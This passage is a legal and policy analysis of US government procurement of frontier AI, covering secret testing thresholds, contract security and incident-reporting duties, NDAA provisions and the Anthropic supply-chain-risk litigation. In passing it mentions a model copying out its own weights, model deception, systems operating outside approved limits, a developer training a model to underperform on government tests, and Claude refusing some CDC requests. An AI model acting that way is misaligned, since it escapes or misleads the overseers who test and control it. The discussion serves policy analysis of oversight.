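The limits on clauses in commercial purchases are another obstacle. Private customers do not normally ask for a model stripped of its safeguards before launch, so a standard clause would need a basis in law or an executive order. The June order is a doubtful basis because it describes the framework as voluntary and does not direct any agency to make participation a condition of purchase. A developer could argue that such a clause turns the framework into the preclearance requirement that Section 3 disclaims. The government would probably answer that the clause applies only to what it buys. Tillipman's scoring advantage largely avoids this problem, which is one reason to take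 her informal route more seriously than the other two.

Developers can also bargain, as they did when the period of access fell from 90 days to 30. They may soon be able to offer an outside audit instead of a government test. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee a month later. An official who wants protection from blame might accept the auditor's report. It would be a weaker check than a government test, since the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their work.

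Such a report could still be useful for the third kind of test. Crowell & Moring describes the accord's internal controls as covering models during training as well as deployment, so an auditor who checks those controls may see models that the company doesn't sell. An agency could ask for the auditor's findings with the other documents it collects before a purchase. That would be easier to negotiate than sending its own testers into the laboratory, although the developer would probably want to remove the most sensitive parts first.

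Finally, the government may not need procurement to get this access. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that participation may become close to mandatory because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. When the order came out, Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* predicted that its force would depend on whether Congress later tied the review to procurement or export rules. Within days, the government imposed the export controls on Anthropic without Congress. These controls applied even though federal buyers were avoiding the company, which meant that a purchasing condition would have had little effect on it.

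### Secret questions and a secret threshold

Tillipman's main objection to the June order is that a standard outsiders cannot see may come to determine who sells AI to the government. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company that lost a contract could challenge visible parts of the decision, such as the solicitation's terms or the scores, but perhaps not the classified benchmark behind them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware pointed to Anthropic as a company already in such a conflict.

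The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. It also finds no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions themselves secret, as Tillipman accepts. OMB already tells agencies to keep their test data from vendors, and the same reasoning applies here. A developer that knew the questions might also train its model to do badly on them to avoid the label, and published attack methods could help real attackers.

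But the government could describe the threshold in general terms without revealing the test questions. For instance, it could say that a model becomes covered if it can break into a well-defended network without human help, while keeping the network, the scoring and the known weaknesses classified. Developers would understand roughly what the label means, and a losing bidder or a member of Congress could ask whether officials had applied it consistently. An adversary might still learn something about what worries the NSA, and a developer could try to stay just below the threshold. Those risks seem smaller than the harm of letting officials use a wholly secret threshold to decide who may sell.

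Tillipman would put CAISI in charge of the public standard, let accredited outside assessors do much of the testing, and confine the NSA's threat information to a classified annex. The Federation of American Scientists would keep the final decision with cleared agencies but have federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models first. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. The extra step would take time, and the government has a model for 30 days at most.

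## What security and incident duties can a contract impose?

To judge how easily a foreign state could steal a model's weights, officials need to know how the developer protects its computers and whether anyone has broken into them. Government tests of what the model can do don't provide this information. Many federal suppliers already have to disclose it under four instruments that officials wrote with other industries in mind: a defense clause on cyber incidents, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), FedRAMP approval for cloud services, and the facility clearance that a company needs for classified work.

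All four protect the government's own information. A developer normally owns its model weights, so the government learns about their security mainly when they are on the same systems as government data.

| Instrument | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Who checks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | A contractor handles sensitive unclassified defense information | 72 hours after discovering an incident, to a Pentagon website | The contractor, though the Pentagon can investigate after an incident | Unclassified systems that hold the information |
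| CMMC | A solicitation requires a certain level | No incident deadline of its own; yearly statement of compliance to a Pentagon database | The company, an accredited assessor or Pentagon staff, depending on the level | Systems that hold the information, and the tools that protect them |
| FedRAMP | An agency puts its data in a company's cloud service | One hour after identifying an incident, to affected agencies, the federal cybersecurity agency and the FedRAMP office | An accredited assessor every year, plus monthly scan results | The cloud service, within an agreed boundary |
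| Facility clearance | Work that requires access to classified information | Immediately, to the Pentagon, for a cyber incident on a classified system | Pentagon security reviews | Owners, senior managers, cleared sites and classified systems |

### After a break-in

The defense clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), applies to information such as controlled engineering drawings that a contractor receives or produces for its contract. The contractor must report an incident even if nothing leaked, because the clause's definition of an incident includes a "potentially adverse effect" on a system.

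The contractor must then work out which computers, accounts and data the intruder reached, including other systems on its network. It must send any malicious software it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center and keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. Investigators can ask for access to any further information or equipment they need. These reports go to a department-wide system rather than to one contracting officer, as GSA's 72-hour notices do. The Pentagon may share what it learns with counterintelligence investigators and others whose work the incident may affect, so one developer's report could help protect another.

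The clause also handles subcontractors better than the Energy Department's AI clause. A subcontractor that holds defense information reports directly to the Pentagon and gives the company that hired it only the report number. A developer can come under these rules without selling anything to the Pentagon. For example, an aircraft manufacturer that wants to put controlled drawings into a developer's cloud service must ensure that the service meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's "Moderate" level and follows the same incident rules.

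Some AI purchases fall outside the clause. Under the 2016 final rule in the Federal Register, contracting officers don't have to include it when they buy only commercial off-the-shelf items, which the seller offers to everyone in the same form. An ordinary chatbot subscription could count as one. The 2025 defense awards also fall outside the clause unless the negotiators added it.

Model weights could sometimes count as covered defense information. The definition includes controlled technical information with a military application, and the clause treats software and data sets as technical information. A version that a developer trains for the Pentagon on military data might well qualify, and the developer would then have to protect its weights wherever it kept them. A general-purpose model almost certainly would not qualify, because the developer didn't create it "in support of the performance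 of the contract".

### How guidance became a condition of sale

OMB created FedRAMP by memorandum in December 2011, and agencies had until June 2014 to bring the cloud services they already used into compliance. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022, eleven years after the memorandum.

To get approval, a provider pays an accredited assessor to test its service against a list of security controls. An agency official reads the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For an AI service, the approval file would show who can log in to the servers, how the company guards its encryption keys and which known flaws it has yet to fix. If the model runs inside the approved service, the agency gets an outside check on the security of that copy of the weights. The check doesn't cover copies the developer keeps elsewhere, which could still be stolen.

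Vendors complained for years that FedRAMP approval was slow and expensive. In March 2025, GSA responded with a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated checks, and that August it began prioritizing AI services. Vendors still needed approval to sell to agencies.

Defense contractors won larger concessions on CMMC. Tillipman traces the program to a 2010 executive order on sensitive unclassified information. The 7012 clause later gave contractors until the end of 2017 to adopt a federal security standard, NIST SP 800-171, but the Pentagon mostly relied on their own assurances that they had. CMMC was meant to check compliance. Its first version, from January 2020, had five levels and required an outside assessment of every contractor it covered.

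After hundreds of critical comments, the Pentagon cut the program to three levels in November 2021 and let companies assess themselves at the lowest level and, for some contracts, at the middle one. The program rule followed in October 2024, and the contract clause took effect on November 10, 2025, fifteen years after the executive order and almost six years after the first version. The Pentagon is phasing in the requirement until November 2028. The stage requiring outside assessments for most middle-level contracts was due to begin on November 10, 2026.

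The Pentagon's final contract clause also drops the August 2024 draft's requirement that companies report any lapse in information security within 72 hours. Those reports could have alerted officials to weak defenses before anyone broke in. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* describes a class deviation that holds contractors to Revision 2 of the underlying standard, so they don't have to adapt each time NIST issues a new revision.

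The Pentagon learns fairly little about a developer from a CMMC certificate. It shows that certain systems met the standard on a certain date, and a senior company official must confirm each year that they still do. A false confirmation could lead to liability under the False Claims Act. But the standard concerns the confidentiality of government information, so an assessor has no reason to ask what a model can do or how the company uses it internally.

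### Clearances and foreign owners

A facility clearance is a finding that a company may handle classified information. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company for work that requires this access. For most defense suppliers, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then carries out the review. The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, a federal regulation, contains the rules.

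This review covers the company itself in more detail than the other three instruments do. The company must disclose any foreign holding of 5 percent or more of its shares, its foreign debts, its large foreign sources of income and any foreign party's power to choose its directors. If the agency finds too much foreign influence, it can require safeguards such as a board committee of U.S. citizens with security clearances. The company must also report later changes and tell the agency when it starts negotiating its sale to a foreign buyer.

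Several frontier developers have raised money from state funds in the Persian Gulf, so the review could reveal investors' rights that the public doesn't know about. A stake below 5 percent might not appear under the ownership question, though a right to appoint a director should appear elsewhere on the form.

A cleared company must also promptly report actual, probable or possible espionage "at any of its locations" to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). That wording isn't limited to sites with classified material. This is the broadest incident duty in the four instruments, but it depends on the company recognizing what happened as espionage.

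Some developers can reach classified users without a clearance of their own. If a cleared cloud provider or integrator runs the model on a classified network, it may be the only company that needs access to classified information. The government would then review that company's owners, but not necessarily the developer's.

### Section 1513 and the security of weights

Congress addressed model weights directly in section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. As reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, it tells the Pentagon to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires. The framework must deal with:

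- insiders who steal or sabotage
- counterfeit parts and poisoned data in the supply chain
- adversaries who tamper with a system
- the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data

It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The Pentagon is to prioritize the most capable systems, and the strictest tier should provide protection similar to that for the government's national security systems.

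The section applies to any entity that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such AI for the Pentagon under "a contract or other agreement", which includes other transaction agreements. These entities must protect, among other things, the weights, the source code, the training data and the details of how the developer built the system. None of the four older instruments lists these items separately as things to protect. But the duty covers only systems the Pentagon has acquired and the components involved in developing and deploying them.

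The Pentagon must amend the DFARS "or take other similar action" to bind companies. An earlier Senate version would have authorized such an amendment but not required it, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*. The framework should build on CMMC as far as feasible, so Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* treats it as an AI counterpart to that program.

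Congress also gave companies grounds to resist the requirements, which must be narrowly tailored to each company's task where practicable. The Pentagon must also weigh their benefits against any slowing of AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast this balancing test with the statement that "speed wins" in the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memo. They think Congress may have to press the department to take tampering and similar risks seriously.

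The statute sets no deadline for the framework or the contract terms. It required only a progress update to the congressional defense committees by June 16, 2026. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has delivered the update, finished the framework or begun to change the DFARS. If the work takes as long as CMMC did, the new terms won't appear in contracts until the early 2030s.

A companion provision with firmer dates, Section 1512, called for a policy on the security of the Pentagon's AI within 180 days and a report by August 31, 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes the policy as covering AI used within the department, so it concerns the Pentagon's own practice more than the developers' laboratories.

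### Proposals for fiscal 2027

The next defense authorization act could add incident reporting. A May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a central Pentagon program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Reportable events would include an AI system operating outside its approved limits and near misses that could have done significant harm. The program would need a way to obtain logs and model information quickly. Contractors and subcontractors could report in good faith without facing adverse contract action for the report itself.

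That protection might persuade a developer's staff to report faults they would otherwise keep quiet about. But the program covers AI "within the Department of Defense", so it probably wouldn't cover an accident in a developer's laboratory with a model the developer hasn't sold.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill mentions a central repository for incidents with autonomous weapons and AI, and security standards for AI agents. It also proposes grants to help small and nontraditional contractors pay for middle-level CMMC certification, which suggests that cost is still a sore point. Neither the House draft's list of provisions nor the AI part of the Senate summary includes a change to section 1513 of the 2026 act. (The House draft has a section 1513 of its own, on autonomous weapons policy.)

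The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a separate bill, goes much further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on June 2, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes the theft of model weights, a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, and attempts by foreign agents to get in through a company's staff. It also includes worrying behavior that the developer hasn't already disclosed, such as deception or a greater ability to automate AI research. The bill is aimed at companies that supply a frontier model to the Pentagon, but for weight theft the definition refers to "an artificial intelligence model", which doesn't have to be the one supplied.

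Congress had not settled any of this by the end of November. The House committee approved its version of the authorization act on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). In the Senate, a motion to take up that chamber's bill was withdrawn on July 23 (BillTrack50, 2026). Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain after the Democrats' election victory. Negotiators were still working on a final text on November 28 (Huber, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal*, 2026).

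### One developer, two sets of computers

Suppose a developer runs an assistant for Pentagon analysts in a separate government cloud, or enclave. The analysts give it sensitive but unclassified documents, and the contract includes the 7012 clause. The developer also has a facility clearance for other work. It keeps the weights of its newest model, which the Pentagon has not bought, on a research cluster in another building, with separate accounts and no government data. The cluster also holds the original copy of the older model that runs in the enclave.

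An intruder with a researcher's stolen password gets into the cluster and copies the newest weights.

| Duty | Government enclave | Research cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 72-hour report under the 7012 clause | Applies | Does not apply while the intrusion stays in the cluster |
| CMMC assessment, if the contract requires one | Applies | Stops at the enclave, except for shared security tools |
| FedRAMP assessment and incident report | Applies | Stops at the enclave |
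| Foreign-ownership review | Covers the cleared company as a whole | Covers the same owners, but not the cluster's security |
| Report of possible espionage to the FBI | Applies | Applies if the cleared company runs the cluster |
| Section 1513, once in contracts | Would cover the older model | Would cover the older model's copy, code and data, but not the new model |

Under the 7012 clause, the developer doesn't have to report the theft, because the cluster holds no defense information and the theft doesn't affect the enclave. If the intruder also tries to enter the enclave and puts it at risk, the developer has 72 hours to report. It must also check any other systems the intruder may have reached as a result for compromised defense information, and the Pentagon can ask for whatever else it needs for its forensic analysis. Investigators following the intruder's path could then examine the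 cluster.

The clause also applies to the cluster if an engineer carelessly copies a few of the analysts' documents there to reproduce a fault, because the cluster is then a system that holds defense information. A careful developer would forbid this, partly for security and partly to avoid the clause's duties.

One of the clause's reporting triggers doesn't depend on where the documents are. If the contract designates the assistant as critical to military logistics, the developer must report an incident that affects its ability to provide the service. Shutting down the whole company network to contain the theft could affect that ability.

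CMMC and FedRAMP assessors would normally look only at the enclave, and companies build enclaves partly to keep assessments small. Sharing equipment weakens the separation. For example, if one login system controls both the enclave and the cluster, the assessors need to examine it and may find weaknesses that would also let someone into the cluster, though they would still learn nothing about the new model.

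The clearance imposes the broadest duty. If the developer suspects that a foreign state took the weights, it should tell the FBI, even if no classified information was involved. Its lawyers could argue that copying a commercial product is ordinary theft, particularly while nobody knows who did it. The duty also might not cover the cluster if a subsidiary set up for government work holds the clearance and the parent company runs the research. Even if the developer tells the FBI, the officials who buy the assistant may not hear about it.

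Section 1513 would help somewhat once it is in contracts, because the developer would have to protect the older model's weights on the cluster, along with the code and data used to build it. If the developer used the same code for the new model, or kept both sets of weights on the same machines, the new model would benefit too. The developer could avoid this by moving the older material to a small secure store, and the instruction to tailor requirements narrowly would support that choice.

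Section 1513 would cover the new model only once the Pentagon acquired it. Since the Pentagon aims to field models within 30 days of release, that might happen a few months after the theft, and the developer would then have to protect weights that the intruder already had.

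## How far can the government push, and what happens when a developer refuses?

A developer that doesn't want to report thefts from its research computers, or open an unreleased model to testers, can turn down any contract that requires either, so the government's leverage as a buyer depends on what the developer would lose by refusing.

### What a developer stands to lose

Each of the Pentagon's July 2025 awards has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), so a full award would equal about 0.5 percent of its revenue. By August 2026, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put the figure above $40 billion, which lowers the share to about 0.25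 percent. For Anthropic, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) implies a share of about 0.15 percent at the end of July 2026.

None of these figures is audited. Annualized revenue projects a recent period, often a single month, over a whole year, so it overstates what a fast-growing company earned in the past twelve months. The 2025 figure is the most reliable because it comes from a named executive. The $40 billion figure comes from a press report, and the $65 billion figure depends on one unnamed source. But even if Anthropic's true rate were half as high, a full award would be about 0.3 percent of it.

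The Pentagon has visibly committed far less than the ceiling. It has obligated $2 million under OpenAI's award, and OpenAI, with revenue of $20 billion a year, takes in that much in less than an hour.

Civilian agencies have paid almost nothing. Under OneGov, a GSA program that negotiates with suppliers for the whole government, OpenAI and Anthropic each set an introductory price of $1 in August 2025. Google then charged 47 cents per agency and xAI 42 cents. The developers presumably wanted something other than revenue, such as getting government employees used to their products and improving their chances of winning later orders. GSA can threaten to take those advantages away, but officials who pay so little are in a weak position to ask for expensive extra tests.

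Exclusion can cost a developer much more than the lost sale, because its model is often part of other companies' products. When Anthropic sued over the government's actions of early 2026, it estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total 2026 revenue, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If that means at least $2 billion, the loss would be at least 20 times the award's maximum annual value.

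The damage also spread beyond defense work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

The estimate comes from the company, which had a reason to show the court large losses, and an injunction cut short most of the measures. In April, the appeals court in Washington called the risk "relatively contained", according to Clearinghouse's database entry on the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic still went public on November 19, raising $81.3 billion, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report by the Romanian news outlet Adevărul. But by then Anthropic had defeated the broadest measures in court, so the share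 sale doesn't show what they would have cost.

### From a negotiation to a blacklist

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while these limits were in force.

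In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses", much like the license GSA later put in its March draft. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft terms from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

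The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was therefore less about current plans than about who sets the limits on military operations. The Pentagon held that the law does, and that a supplier should not add its own.

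Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. He also raised the possibility of treating it as essential and using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies' production for national defense, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

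On February 26, Amodei publicly refused. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. GSA quickly suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi testing platform, and the National Nuclear Security Administration quickly issued stop-work orders.

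Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft terms, saying "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, which different courts review. Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
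|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Someone may sabotage a system, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority; yes, according to the dissent |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |
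| Latest known position, November 2026 | Ruling for Anthropic stands | Designation in force, with a rehearing request pending |

The government's case began with a four-page memo by Michael, dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. He also objected that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

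The government also cited two incidents. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In a comment to another Pentagon supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

Anthropic replied that it could not interfere with a model once the Pentagon was running it. The company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down the deployed model. It enforces its usage policy only through the contract. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

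Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements, given it no chance to respond beforehand and misapplied the statute. By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model and argued instead that the company might deliver a tampered update. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier and end its contracts lawfully, but she objected to the ban on all federal use and to the boycott Hegseth had imposed on private companies.

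The D.C. Circuit's majority, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and gave the Pentagon extra deference on national security. It read "manipulate" in FASCSA to mean operate or control, even without bad intent. The majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

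The majority relied on the CDC refusals and the questions about the operation. It also found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates to it, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm critical of the decision. The majority considered the Pentagon's concern reasonable because people could die if a model refused to cooperate in combat.

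The majority also rejected both constitutional claims. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. On the free speech claim, it concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the court recognized the department's authority to exclude a supplier for such a refusal.

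Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded from its list of harms and its legislative history that it is aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She argued that under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is able and willing to enforce a restriction that the department thinks unreasonable.

The courts' different readings of the two statutes are compatible, because only section 3252 mentions an adversary. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile, since both courts considered the same events. Michael's memo offers some support for each finding, because it lists both Anthropic's insistence on its terms and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as reasons the risk had grown.

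Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a report by the small blog Bot Mutiny. Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was public at that point.

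It is unclear how far the surviving designation reaches. By mid-October the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which Steptoe considers necessary for a broad ban. Government lawyers had earlier told the California court that the section 3252 designation did not stop defense contractors from using Claude in other work, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. That scope is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced.

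On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan site. "Well, who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked. He described broader limits than the two Anthropic defended in court.

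### What the case leaves unknown about disclosure

The Pentagon wanted freedom to use Claude. Lin's account of the negotiations includes no demand for test results, notice of training runs or access to models inside the company. The case therefore shows how much pressure the government will apply to get a term it cares about, but not whether it cares as much about getting information.

Anthropic's case shows that heavy pressure can fail. The company kept its two limits even though it expected to lose billions of dollars. It had given up its other restrictions before Hegseth made any public threat. Other developers accepted the lawful-use term, but their agreements don't show whether they did so because they feared exclusion. They may have minded the term less.

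A developer might respond differently to a demand for information. Anthropic said that dropping the two limits would contradict its founding purpose. Few developers could make that objection to filing a confidential report on a security breach. But a company that readily accepts military uses might fight a demand to disclose its training methods, which a competitor could copy if they leaked.

It is also unclear whether the government could use FASCSA to punish a refusal to disclose. The government could argue that the Pentagon can't rule out a hidden fault if a developer withholds its test results, and that the majority's reading requires no hostile motive. That argument is plausible for a model the Pentagon is using. For a research model it doesn't use, officials would have to explain how the missing test results endanger a system it does have.

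Excluding a developer that refuses to disclose information also leaves the government knowing less about that developer. When an agency stops using a model, it loses the contract rights that let it ask about the model, receive notices of changes and run tests. Exclusion may still frighten other developers into answering questions.

The designation may also produce a different kind of information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that contractors whose agreements include the standard FASCSA clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work and report it. Those reports could show the Pentagon where it depends on Claude, which it couldn't see when it was a willing customer, but they wouldn't include information about Anthropic's laboratories.

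The lawsuit has already made some information public. Anthropic's chief science officer and head of public sector described in sworn declarations how the company delivers Claude to the military. Before the Pentagon approves each new model, Pentagon testers and outside cloud companies check the model's security and give it prompts that imitate real work. They compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

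The Pentagon therefore had its own test results, but Michael's memo does not discuss them. The memo's main warning, about interference during an operation, relied on a misunderstanding of the technology that Lin thought Anthropic could easily have corrected. Under Pentagon rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. More disclosure from Anthropic would not have helped unless it reached whoever was writing the assessment.

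### Candor and reliability

Seventeen former senior national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They were concerned about safeguards, but the same threat could also affect what companies tell officials. The government used an executive's question about an operation as evidence against Anthropic. A cautious lawyer at another developer might now advise staff to ask fewer questions and write less about what the model does badly.

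Thirty-eight people who work at major AI companies similarly told the California court that the government's actions would chill debate among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong.

The military has a serious counterargument. Commanders who build a model into their plans need to know that it will still work when fighting starts. A truck supplier doesn't get to approve each journey, and the Pentagon saw the proposed calls for exceptions as a demand for that kind of approval. A developer's terms can also affect contractors that build on its model, since a weapons maker can't rely on a model if the terms prohibit the weapon it is making.

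The Pentagon's need for a reliable supplier is a good reason to replace Anthropic, which had offered to help with the switch, but a much weaker reason to tell unrelated companies to stop dealing with it. Reliability also depends on candor, because a buyer has to know in advance which requests a model will refuse and which tasks it does badly. If a developer accepted every lawful use despite private doubts about whether its model could handle them, the contract would be easier to sign, but relying on the developer would be more dangerous.

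There is little evidence so far that developers have become less open. About a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access to it, and its testing agreement with CAISI continued. But Anthropic had already shown that it would speak up even when doing so harmed it, and by then a court order protected it. Other developers would be more likely to withhold information, and outsiders could hardly detect that, because a company that decides not to mention a worrying test result leaves no public sign of its decision.

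The government could reduce the risk by promising not to use honest reports against the company that makes them. The House draft of the fiscal 2027 defense act contains such a protection for AI incidents. An agency could write a similar promise into a contract without waiting for Congress, while keeping the right to stop using the product if a report shows it is unsafe.

### Legal limits on a reporting clause

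To fill the largest gap in its knowledge, the government could add a clause to its contracts with every developer that sells it a model. Within 30 days of starting to use a new model internally, the developer would have to report any dangerous abilities its tests had found, even if the government never bought that model. No current contract is known to contain such a clause, and a developer could challenge one on several grounds.

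Presidents usually base government-wide contract conditions on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them set policy for an economical and efficient procurement system. The leading case is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). President Carter had announced voluntary limits on wages and prices for the whole economy, then required companies with large federal contracts to certify compliance. The D.C. Circuit upheld the requirement, finding it closely enough linked to economy and efficiency because lower prices could save the government money.

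The unions also argued that Carter had made the voluntary limits mandatory, which Congress had not authorized. The court disagreed, reasoning that nobody has a right to a government contract. The reasoning in *Kahn* would help an administration answer the objection that making the June 2026 testing framework a condition of sale turns it into a licensing requirement.

The government would find it harder to show the required link to economy and efficiency for the reporting clause. It could argue that a developer's internal model is often the next version of the product, so early warning helps agencies avoid buying something they will soon have to remove. The developer would reply that a report on a model no agency will ever use saves the government nothing.

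Later cases on COVID-19 vaccination favor the developer. In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that the president probably could not use the 1949 act to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated. In an earlier ruling in the same case, the court had distinguished making the government's purchasing efficient from making contractors more efficient. A clause about a developer's internal research looks more like the second. It would be more likely to survive a challenge if it covered only models that the developer expects to offer to agencies within, say, a year.

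Commercial purchases raise a separate problem because the government may add only clauses with a basis in law or commercial practice. In *CGI Federal v. United States* (2015), the Medicare agency had offered contractors new terms that could delay their payment for months. The Federal Circuit held that the terms broke this rule because they did not match commercial practice and the agency had not obtained a waiver.

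Ordinary business customers don't receive reports on models they aren't buying, so the reporting clause would probably fail the test of commercial practice. A new executive order could supply the missing authority, but then the president would have to show the link to economy and efficiency. A statute would solve both problems. Without one, a company would normally have to challenge the clause before the deadline for offers. Under *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007), a bidder that stays silent about an obvious defect in a solicitation generally can't challenge it after losing.

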